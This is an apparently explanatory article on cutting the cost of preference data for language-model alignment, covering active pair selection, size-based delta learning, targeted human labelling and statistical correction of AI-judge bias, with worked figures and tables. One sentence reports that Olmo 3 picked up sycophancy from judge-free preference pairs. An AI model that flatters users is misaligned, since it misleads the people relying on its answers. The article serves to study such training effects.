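| A | 4.8 | 4.7 to 4.9 |
| B | 4.6 | 4.4 to 4.8 |
| C | 4.0 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| D | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 |
| E | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 |

The next table shows which pair each rule would choose. The ninth method, which needs no judge, comes later.

| Rule | How it works | Pair chosen |
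|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw two answers at random | Any two |
| UltraFeedback | Judge four random answers, then pair the best with one of the other three | Depends on the draw |
| MaxMin | Judge every answer, then pair the best with the worst | A and E, if the predictions are right |
| InfoMax | Pair the answers whose comparison is hardest to predict | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Draw a random score from each range and take the highest, then repeat until a different answer wins | Two of A, B and C |
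| MaxMinLCB | Take the answer with the best worst case, then the rival with the best chance of beating it | A and C |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | Draw a random score from each range and take the highest, then draw again and take the lowest | Usually A and E |
| DeltaUCB | Pair the answer with the highest upper limit with the one with the lowest lower limit | C and E |

InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a learner finds out about its options by comparing two at a time. InfoMax explores whatever is most uncertain. In the example, the Bradley-Terry formula gives C anywhere from a 17% to a 97% chance of beating D. DTS and MaxMinLCB try to find the best option while wasting few comparisons on bad ones.

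The team's own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, instead select pairs that may have a wide gap in quality. DeltaUCB selects C over A because C might be worth 5.2, which is 4.0 points above E's lower limit. If C turns out to be mediocre, the networks still learn something from the label about similar answers.

### Why looking for the best answers failed

The judge, Qwen3-235B, scored each selected answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer with the higher average became the preferred one. The team used DPO to train a Tülu 3 8B policy on each set of pairs, and separately trained a reward model. Before this training, the policy averaged 0.506 on four benchmarks and the reward model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The table gives the gains over those figures.

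| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Average score, preferred answer | Average score, rejected answer | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4.7 | 3.8 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.9 | 1.6 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.9 | 4.7 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
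| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB found two excellent answers for each prompt, which left little contrast between them. The gap between the two answers was 0.3 points for DTS and 0.2 for MaxMinLCB, compared with about 1 point for random selection. Two excellent answers are a good result in a bandit problem, where the learner is penalized whenever it tries a poor option. In preference training, a poor answer does no harm as the rejected half of a pair, and it makes the contrast clearer.

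InfoMax failed for a different reason. It kept choosing answers from small, older models because the networks were most uncertain about these models, which occasionally wrote a good answer but often failed. Even the preferred answers in its pairs averaged only 3.7. Training on these pairs produced a reasonable reward model but a weak policy.

When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average policy gains for DRTS and DeltaUCB were +0.114 and +0.101, still more than twice the gain from random selection. The reward model results were less robust, averaging +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the +0.278 for random selection in the table. Tuning may explain some of the difference between the active rules and random selection, because the team chose each active rule's settings by its benchmark results, and random selection had no such settings.

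AlpacaEval 2, which relies on an AI judge, accounts for much of the policy gains. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random selection, so both new rules still beat random selection. Their advantage depends more on the training method. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that adjusts for answer length, random pairs gained 0.166 and DRTS pairs 0.181. That difference is no larger than the variation between SimPO runs with different seeds.

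An AI judge made the labels in these experiments. It agreed with people 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval data, so the results don't show which rule would work best with human labels. When a Skywork reward model did the labelling instead, the trained policies were significantly worse, even though the reward model scored higher than the judge on RewardBench 2 (0.839 against 0.744).

### What it costs to save labels

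Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by the bandit rules. But reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection.

These savings in labels require many more candidates. Thirty answers for each of about 60,000 prompts is about 1.8 million answers in total. The table uses the same illustrative prices as before: $0.001 per candidate, $1 per human label and $0.002 per AI label.

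| Selection | Pairs | Candidates | Cost with people | Cost with an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60,000 | 120,000 | $60,120 | $240 |
| DRTS or DeltaUCB | 5,000 | 150,000 | $5,150 | $160 |
| DRTS or DeltaUCB | 10,000 | 300,000 | $10,300 | $320 |
| DRTS or DeltaUCB | 60,000 | 1,800,000 | $61,800 | $1,920 |

Active selection would cut costs by more than 80% if people did the labelling. With an AI judge, it breaks even at 7,500 pairs, although the policy should still be better than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

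The computing time required supports the same conclusion. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating all the answers took 600 GPU-hours, judging them took another 600, and running the selection took 32. They judged every answer in advance so they could test many selection rules on the same data. A developer using DRTS would judge only two of the 30 answers per prompt, which should take about 40 GPU-hours and bring the total to 672. Random selection needs only two answers per prompt, which would take about 80 GPU-hours to generate and judge. If computing time scales evenly with the number of prompts, 80 GPU-hours would produce about 7,200 actively chosen pairs.

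The 20 networks also benefited from being built on the Skywork model, which had already been trained on a large preference dataset. In a language or specialist field with no good reward model, the first predictions would probably be worse and the savings smaller.

Generating candidates with fewer models reduces the cost and keeps most of the gain, provided the pool includes both strong and weak models. In a separate comparison, DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. With only the 15 largest, the gain fell to 0.017 because even the worst answer was fairly good.

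### Assuming the larger model is right

If a wide gap in quality matters so much, a developer could try to create one without a judge. Geng and colleagues paired a larger model's answer with a smaller model's and always treated the larger model's as better. They call this delta learning because the policy learns from the difference between the two answers.

Geng's team ran their main test on the prompts from the Tülu 3 preference dataset, for which GPT-4o had scored answers from strong models at a cost of about $10,000. They replaced those answers with ones from Qwen 2.5 3B, paired with worse ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training on the new pairs raised the Tülu 3 8B policy's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. Generating the new preferred answers also cut the computation for data generation to about 6% of the original.

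The team then had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs. Its labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of them, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9. Both policies were trained on the same answers, so this is good evidence that GPT-4o's labels added little here.

ActiveUltraFeedback's ninth method applies the size rule to Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the two models behind Olmo 3's judge-free pairs. The method gave the largest policy gain (+0.137) but a reward model gain of only +0.100. At the illustrative prices, its 60,000 pairs would cost $120, all of it for generation.

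Melikidze's team attributes the weak reward model to a lack of variety in its training answers. A reward model has to rank answers from many sources, but this one was trained on answers from only two Qwen models. It could reduce its training loss by learning to recognise which of the two had written an answer, which doesn't help it rank other models' answers. The method also did worse than random selection when the team trained policies with SimPO or IPO, both alternatives to DPO.

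### When the assumption fails

Curci and colleagues work out how much a fixed pair of models gives away. Take any feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as headings, and let p be the share of the larger model's answers that have it and q the share of the smaller model's. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone, tossing a coin when the two answers match, is right with probability

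1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, picking the answer with headings, and choosing at random when both or neither have them, identifies the larger model's answer 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change that figure, so the bias is systematic. The bias can also go in opposite directions on different tasks. It may then cancel out across the whole dataset, but a policy can still learn one shortcut for mathematics and the opposite one for code.

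In their data, Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs. In the judge-ranked dataset they used for comparison, the preferred answer was longer in 55%. The OLMo 2 pairs had little length bias, but formatting could still reveal which answer was preferred. For two of the fixed pairs, the team trained a classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers to school mathematics problems using formatting alone. It scored 83% for one pair, from the OLMo 2 family, and 100% for the other, compared with 50% for chance.

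The policies learned to rank these fixed pairs much more reliably than the judge-ranked ones, but improved less on the benchmarks. This is consistent with the policies having learned shortcuts. Curci's team did not remove the shortcuts and retrain, so other differences between the datasets may also have contributed.

Using more models weakens the shortcuts. When the team drew answers from nine models and used benchmark scores instead of model size to pick the preferred answer, Gemma 2 2B's average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points and Qwen2 1.5B's from 0.6 to 1.5. Mistral 7B did not benefit.

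Simply mixing pairs from different model families does not always help. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports that training on pairs from several families together worked less well than using the best family alone, and training on them one after another left the policy worse than before. Training a separate LoRA adapter on each family and then merging the adapters worked better. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score on reasoning tasks by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single family, but required three training runs.

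Model size can also be a poor guide to which answer is better. Gemma 2 2B does better on Curci's benchmarks than Qwen1.5 4B, which has twice as many parameters. Even within a family, choosing the larger model's answer works badly when the two models are about equally good at a task. Suppose the larger model solves 90% of problems and the smaller one 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly one of them is right on 26% of problems, and the larger model is right on only 69% of those. If the smaller model solved just 30% of problems, the larger model would be right on 95% of the problems that only one of them solved.

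Geng and colleagues trained on preference pairs from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The policy improved more as the average gap between GPT-4o's scores for the two models' answers grew, up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the policy worse. They suspect this happened because both answers were far better than the policy's own, so making the rejected answer less likely also discouraged good behaviour.

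The plateau at 0.55 is hard to reconcile with ActiveUltraFeedback, where random pairs already had a gap of about 1 point and much wider gaps still helped a lot. The two teams used different judges, and ActiveUltraFeedback labelled each pair by the pair's scores, so the gaps could never be negative. A developer shouldn't treat 0.55 as a general threshold.

Geng's team also proves a condition for success in a much simpler model, logistic regression. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ measure how closely the policy, the larger model and the smaller model match the ideal solution, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training is certain to help at first if

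(a₁ − a₂) × (1 − a₀²) > a₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the two models points in the same direction as the policy's existing errors. For an 80% accurate policy learning from models that are 70% and 60% accurate, the left side is about 0.10, so the overlap must stay below 0.12, out of a possible maximum of about 1.0. When there are many parameters and the models' errors are unrelated to the policy's, the overlap is usually tiny. But real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may well be related.

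The size rule is also a poor choice for traits that don't improve with size, such as sycophancy, which Olmo 3 picked up from its judge-free pairs.

### Measuring the quality of a pair

Huang and Goyal (2025) tested fixed labels more directly in *DCRM*. For each prompt, they paired an answer from Gemma 2 9B with one from Mistral 7B, then labelled the pairs in two ways. ArmoRM, a reward model, labelled Gemma's answer as better in about 70% of pairs, while the fixed rule labelled it as better in all of them.

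| Policy | Before training | Reward model's labels | Gemma always preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.6% | 14.1% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.2% | 20.0% | 10.3% |

These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o mini as judge. The answers were identical in both cases, so the difference came from the labels. The fixed rule disagreed with ArmoRM on about 30% of pairs. In Geng's test, the size rule disagreed with GPT-4o on 19.5%. If every disagreement were a random error by the rule, the 1/(1 − 2e)² multiplier would be 6.3 for Huang and Goyal's pairs and 2.7 for Geng's. But not all of them were random. For instance, Gemma used more emojis, and the policies trained on the fixed labels learned such habits.

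To predict which pairs will be useful, Huang and Goyal compare the difference in quality with the total difference between the answers:

pair quality = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + probability gap + 1)

The edit distance is the number of tokens to change to turn one answer into the other. The probability gap is the difference between the log-probabilities the starting policy gives the two answers. A pair with a reward gap of 2 and a total distance of 500 scores 0.00076. A pair with a reward gap of 1 and a total distance of 250 scores 0.00092, so it is the better pair by this measure despite its smaller reward gap.

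The pair quality measure favours two similar answers with a clear difference in quality. Across the trained policies, a dataset's average pair quality had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Choosing the pair with the highest score from an existing pool of answers also improved results. DRTS, by contrast, ignores similarity and often pairs answers from very different models. Neither team compared the two approaches.

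For reasoning tasks, even the correctness of the final answer may be a weak guide to how useful a pair is for training. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on four kinds of pairs from the same 3,500 mathematics problems. Training it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones raised its mathematics score from 71.1% to 73.0%. But training it to prefer one incorrect answer to another raised the score to 71.9%, and even preferring incorrect answers to correct ones improved it somewhat.

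The team concludes that much of the useful signal is in the reasoning. But if reversed labels also help, some of the gain may come from the training itself, regardless of which answer is labelled as better. In Geng's experiments, by contrast, reversing the labels made the policy worse.

The same team also had gpt-oss-120b rate the reasoning in 16,500 pairs. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps in ratings worked as well as training on all 16,500, or better. The most reliable criterion was whether each step followed from the one before. Selecting pairs this way saves training compute but again requires a judge, which has to produce at least 165,000 outputs because five ratings are averaged for each answer.

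### Choosing prompts before generating answers

All these selection methods work on answers that already exist, so they can't reduce the cost of generating them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, choose the prompts first. Their system groups similar prompts into clusters, generates answers to a few from each, and has a reward model label them. It then measures how far the policy disagrees with each label:

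disagreement = log π(rejected answer) − log π(preferred answer)

where π is the policy's probability of writing the answer. If the policy is eight times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, the disagreement is 2.1. The system draws more prompts from clusters with high average disagreement, with a bonus for clusters it has rarely tried so that it doesn't keep selecting near-identical prompts. Across three policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this used about a third of the compute needed to train on every prompt, with comparable results.

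The measure has a weakness when the labeller makes mistakes. If the policy already favours the better answer but the reward model prefers the worse one, the disagreement is high, so the system looks for more prompts of that kind. Length can also distort the measure. A long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so unless the developer corrects for this, the measure will favour prompts on which the reward model prefers the longer answer.

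## Sending human labels where they matter most

An AI judge can label every pair a developer generates, but developers can usually afford human labels for only a few. Choosing those pairs at random wastes most of the human labels. If the judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs, three out of four human labels will just repeat the judge's.

Three systems choose more carefully where to use human labels. RLTHF finds labels that the AI judge probably got wrong and has people redo them. Hybrid Preferences predicts which kinds of pair are worth having a person label. Skywork-Reward-V2 uses human labels as examples for AI judges, which then label many more pairs.

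### Finding the judge's likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start by having GPT-4o label every pair. They train a reward model on those labels, then use it to score the same pairs:

gap = r(answer the judge preferred) − r(answer the judge rejected)

The reward model mostly learns patterns that recur across the data, so a large gap means that the judge's label fits those patterns. A gap near or below zero means that the pair shows none of the patterns the model learned, or that the label conflicts with most of the others. When the team sorted the pairs by gap, the labels at the low end were much less accurate.

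The system keeps the AI labels with large positive gaps. It flips those with strongly negative gaps without human review, and sends people the pairs whose gaps are slightly less negative. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels it treats as reliable, leaving out many of the doubtful pairs in between. Each round uses human labels for 1% of the full dataset. After six or seven rounds, the latest reward model relabels everything, and DPO trains a policy on the result.

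The team tested this on 161,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it started from.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
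| RLTHF, with 6% (dialogue) or 7% (summaries) human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

At $1 a label, RLTHF would cut the cost of human labelling for the dialogue data from $161,000 to about $9,700. With 4,000 test prompts, its lead over full human labelling is about two standard errors on each task, not counting variation between training runs.

### How 6% of the labels beat all of them

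The corrections in this experiment came from existing datasets rather than new labelling, and Xu and colleagues had already changed many of the labels in those datasets. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. The "human" labels in the table are therefore the predictions of a reward model trained on the whole human dataset. A developer starting from scratch would not have that model.

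Its labels are also more consistent than people's. RLTHF's reward model agreed with its labels on 88.0% of summary pairs, whereas two people agree on only about 75%. Real annotators would give noisier answers, especially on the difficult pairs that RLTHF selects, and the system would then repeat each mistake four times. Xu's team expects people to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label, which is plausible but untested.

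The team thinks RLTHF beats the full human set because its reward model is trained on cleaner data. A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, because random errors average out over many labels. The team's own label flipping supports this explanation, since it raised the dialogue win rate for full human labelling from 51.0% to 55.7% without any new human work. RLTHF's lead over the original human labels is 7.1 points, so a developer who already had those labels could have gained about two thirds of that lead by cleaning them.

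The comparison with random human labels doesn't show how much the choice of pairs matters, because the random labels replaced GPT-4o's without the repetition and filtering used in the full method. A separate test started from GPT-4o mini's labels and ran five rounds on the dialogue data. The full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without repetition and filtering, the targeted labels raised it only to 75.8%, and without any human labels it reached 75.7%. The method therefore needs human labels as well as repetition and filtering, but human labels on random pairs might also have worked well with the same treatment.

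### Predicting which mixture will work

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, 2024) looks for the kinds of pair on which human labels help, rather than examining each label as RLTHF does. A team at Ai2, a research institute, collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs. The team built many versions of this dataset, each with a different selection of human labels, and trained a reward model on each.

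They then fitted a regression that predicts a reward model's score on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs. Its inputs are counts of how many of the pairs sent to people have each of several features, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers. The regression includes squared terms, so it can represent a benefit that rises and then falls as people label more pairs of one kind. The team could then compare candidate mixtures without training a reward model on each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

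The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and beat a dataset labelled entirely by people. The team found similar patterns in three other preference datasets. Human labels tended to help most on pairs whose prompts raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that the judge can handle simple prompts, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the judge.

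The predictor was trained on RewardBench scores and the final comparison also used RewardBench, which gave the chosen mixture an advantage over the all-human dataset. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores often did no better on other benchmarks. The method also saves money only if the predictor works on new data, because the team needed human labels for all 10,000 pairs to build it. At $1 a label, those labels cost $10,000, while labelling 37% of a new set of the same size would cost $3,700.

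### Human labels as examples for the judge

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu's team gathered 40 million already labelled pairs from more than 40 public sources. People verified a small share of them over eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. Each verified pair then determined how many similar pairs to fetch from the unverified pool. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct answer, the number is

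8 if p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

The process adds eight similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and one for each pair it got right with a probability of 0.95. A group of language models labels the new pairs after reading up to eight similar examples with human verdicts. Unlike RLTHF, this process sends difficult pairs to AI judges, with human labels as guidance.

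These rounds covered about a million pairs. To process the rest without people, the team trained another reward model only on human-verified data. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model from the earlier rounds. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the system had kept and 92% of those it had flipped.

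In an early, 16-million-pair version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the reward model trained on the small starting set. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. When the team ran the eight rounds with AI judges but no human guidance, the average benchmark score was 74.2. The full process scored 79.0, which rose to 83.0 when the team also put back discarded pairs with their labels flipped.

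Human labels helped much more when people had better instructions and tools. In a smaller experiment, labels from people who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when people also had notes on what the user wanted and how to judge the answers, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well. A developer who pays for quick impressions may therefore gain little from choosing carefully which comparisons people label.

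The curated data also helped in training policies. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks after reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 34.4 with the team's older 27-billion-parameter one.

### Dividing $50,000

The figure of 290,000 pairs understates the work, because the team used all its human labels to decide which pairs to keep. They report that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, but their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months would give a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, those would cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

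Their budgeting recipe starts with a target benchmark score and uses their results to estimate how many curated pairs it requires. The developer then divides the money among three kinds of work. With h for the number of human-verified pairs, the example prices give

budget = $0.50 × h + $0.05 × guided AI labels + $0.01 × automatically filtered pairs

Liu and colleagues suggest that roughly 100,000 human-verified pairs are enough for a strong reward model. Most of the remaining money goes to automatic filtering, until another million pairs adds less than a chosen threshold, such as 0.3 points.

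In their worked example, 100,000 human-verified pairs would use up the whole $50,000, so they propose halving that number. Even then, the rest of their plan takes the total over budget. The table uses three million for their "several million" filtered pairs and adds a split that fits the budget.

| Work | Price per pair | Proposed split | A split within $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verification | $0.50 | 50,000 pairs, $25,000 | 50,000 pairs, $25,000 |
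| AI labels guided by human examples | $0.05 | 500,000 pairs, $25,000 | 240,000 pairs, $12,000 |
| Automatic filtering | $0.01 | 3 million pairs, $30,000 | 1.3 million pairs, $13,000 |
| Total | | $80,000 | $50,000 |

Even the smaller plan produces about 1.6 million pairs, well above the team's target of 290,000. However, the team did not test whether 50,000 human-verified pairs would guide the other stages as well as their larger set did.

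### Why targeting worked when mixing did not

In the split that fits, half the money goes to people, who label about 3% of the pairs. Banerjee's team spent an even larger share on people, but almost all of its mixtures of human and synthetic pairs failed, probably because the two kinds differed in style. In RLTHF and Hybrid Preferences, by contrast, people and the AI judge label the same pool of answers, so a human label changes only which answer is marked as better.

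The human labels also affect pairs that nobody reviewed. GPT-4o was right on 74.7% of the dialogue pairs in Xu's test. Even if every human label corrected a mistake, labelling 6% of the pairs would raise a dataset's accuracy to at most 80.7%. RLTHF's reward model reached 89.6%, so much of the improvement must have come from applying the corrections to similar pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2 does this more directly by showing human verdicts to the judges.

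This works only if the corrections reveal a pattern in the judge's mistakes. If the mistakes are random, correcting one pair gives no information about the next.

### Whose preferences the human labels serve

All three systems treat each pair as having one correct label. Skywork's annotators gave priority to uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The team acknowledges that its fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences. If an AI judge predicts some people's choices less accurately than others', a system optimized only for high average accuracy can represent those people poorly.

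Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, published in October, propose a way to share a limited number of human labels among people. A small Qwen model reads a person's profile and predicts the probability p that they would prefer answer A. Three larger models make the same prediction, with an average of μ. The expected error in the small model's label is then

μ × (1 − p)² + (1 − μ) × p²

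If the small model gives A a probability of 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the expected error is 0.57. It is 0.25 if all the models give 0.5, and 0.09 if they all give 0.9. A pair on which the models favour different responses therefore takes priority over one on which they all give 0.5.

The system multiplies this error by two weights. The first is fixed and favours any group the developer chooses, such as students who prefer hints to full answers in a tutoring app. The second favours people whose labels are currently less accurate, where accuracy is one minus a person's average error. At the team's main setting, someone with an accuracy of 0.77 gets about 1.6 times the weight of someone with 0.87. The system updates a person's expected accuracy after each choice, so it stops favouring them once it has collected enough of their labels.

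The team trained policies with true labels for 20% of the pairs and the small model's predictions for the rest. These policies achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from using true labels for every pair. Choosing the pairs on which the small model was least certain, with the same priorities, achieved only 40% to 49%.

In this test, choosing informative pairs mattered more than choosing whom to favour. The priorities had a large effect on the labels but hardly any on the policies. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, with no extra weight for those with less accurate labels, gave that group over a third of the budget. Its label accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points, while average accuracy fell. But in the two collections where the team trained policies under four settings, the results for people seen in training varied by at most 0.13 points.

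The people were also fictional, and a language model had generated their preferences. Ding and colleagues tested the selection method on answers from 3,130 real survey respondents in the United States, where it improved average accuracy by about 3.5 points over the best alternative. They did not train policies on those answers, so it is unclear whether real minorities would benefit.

### Mistakes the judge is sure of

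The main weakness of targeting is that people may never check the labels a judge gets wrong with confidence. In RLTHF, a strong bias can even make wrong labels look the most reliable. Suppose the judge nearly always prefers the longer answer. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, so pairs in which the judge wrongly chose a long answer have large gaps, and the system keeps those labels. The few pairs in which the judge correctly chose a short answer have low gaps, so the system sends them to people or flips their labels.

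As a safeguard, Xu's team has people check a sample of the most trusted labels before the first round. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 pairs for the full dialogue set. This check would reveal a judge that had misunderstood the task. But if 2% of the trusted labels shared the same mistake, the sample would contain only about three such labels, which would be easy to dismiss as noise.

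A second opinion from another model often doesn't help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two models that return only a probability for each permitted answer, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three ordinary AI judges on tasks with human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the other judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. The corresponding figures for the Decider were 86.5% and 47.9%. The judges were scoring single answers against written criteria, so the rates may differ for preference pairs.

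Ding's selection method relies on larger models to detect the small model's mistakes, so it would also miss any mistake the larger models share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that low confidence did help identify errors on most of their tasks. But passing uncertain cases from Jev to another AI judge improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the ideal cutoff.

AI judges can also be wrong when they all agree. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports a human check of AI labels for grammar corrections, using 50 pairs on which three judges agreed and 50 on which they split. Among pairs where the human annotators reached a consensus, they agreed with 77.4% of the unanimous labels and 57.9% of the split ones. If the judges were unanimous on 80% of 10,000 pairs and those rates held, sending all 2,000 split pairs to people would fix about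 840 mistakes and leave about 1,800 among the unanimous pairs.

A developer can measure this limit before choosing a system. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) calculates the share of a judge's errors in which the judge gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9. If 60 of a judge's 150 mistakes are that confident, the share is 40%, and those 60 would remain even if people reviewed every less confident pair perfectly. A low share is a good sign only if the judge is often confident, because a judge that is nearly always unsure would send almost every pair to people.

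Hybrid Preferences avoids part of this problem because it selects pairs by their features, whether or not the judge is confident. It can still miss a bias that none of its chosen features captures. Skywork's method compares the reward model with human verdicts, so it can find confident mistakes in the human-verified set. But its annotators disagreed with about one in seven of the labels that the final filter kept.

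The simplest protection is to set aside some human labels for randomly chosen pairs, including those on which the judge is most confident. If 5% of the confident labels are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 human labels. At $1 each, these would cost less than 5% of what RLTHF would spend on human labels for the dialogue data. The same random sample can also be used to correct estimates made from the whole AI-labelled set.

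## Correcting a large AI-labelled set with a small human sample

A random sample of human labels shows how often an AI judge is wrong and in which direction. If the judge chooses one kind of answer 10 percentage points more often than people do in the sample, a developer can subtract 10 points from the judge's rate for the whole dataset. Survey statisticians have made corrections like this since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers now call the method prediction-powered inference. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to DPO, with the aim of training a policy mostly on AI labels without passing on the judge's bias.

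### What an AI judge adds to 400 human labels

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer an answer with bullet points to one in plain prose. The judge prefers the bulleted answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, chosen at random and labelled by both, the judge again prefers it in 70% and people prefer it in 60%. The judge and the people disagree on 20% of the 400. In 15% only the judge chose the bulleted answer, and in 5% only the person did. The corrected estimate is

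0.70 − (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.60

The 400 human labels give 60% on their own, so the judge can only make the estimate more precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the corrected estimate. With n pairs labelled only by the judge and h labelled by both, it is

judge's share × (1 − judge's share) / n + (disagreement rate − bias²) / h

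= 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000 + (0.20 − 0.10²) / 400 = 0.000021 + 0.000475 = 0.000496

The variance from the human labels alone is 0.6 × 0.4 / 400, or 0.000600. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as an estimate from 484 human labels alone, about 1.2 times as many as the developer bought.

A weighted version does better:

corrected share = human share + weight × (judge's share of the 10,000 − judge's share of the 400)

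A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of labels move together. Both chose the bulleted answer in 55% of the 400 pairs, while unrelated labels with the same averages would both have chosen it in 42%. The covariance is the difference, 0.13, and the best weight is

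(0.13 / 0.21) × (10,000 / 10,400) = 0.60

| Estimate | Bias | Variance | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 10 points | 0.000021 | 0.5 points | n/a |
| People alone, 400 pairs | none | 0.000600 | 2.4 points | 400 |
| Corrected, weight 1 | none | 0.000496 | 2.2 points | 484 |
| Corrected, weight 0.60 | none | 0.000407 | 2.0 points | 590 |

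With the best weighting, the human sample is as informative as a human-only sample about 1.5 times its size. At the illustrative prices, with one judge call per pair, 10,400 AI labels cost about $21 and save 190 human labels, which cuts the human bill from $590 to $400. The AI labels are worth buying, but when the aim is an unbiased answer, a judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs and costs a five-hundredth as much per label removes only about a third of the human work.

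Buying more AI labels would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the gain cannot exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. In the example, ρ² is 0.34, so the limit is 1.5, and the gain with 10,000 labels is already almost that high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4. Its simulations show a gain of about 1.5 times at that level.

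When people and the judge each split their choices evenly between the two kinds of answer, the limit depends only on the disagreement rate e:

largest gain = 1 / (4 × e × (1 − e))

This is 1.6 at 80% agreement, 2.8 at 90% and 5.3 at 95%. The higher figures are out of reach on many tasks because people disagree with each other. On Google's Reddit summaries, even a perfect judge would match a given person only about 85% of the time, so the limit is about 2. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that ranking models requires continued sampling of human preferences, even with a very accurate judge, because those preferences are noisy.

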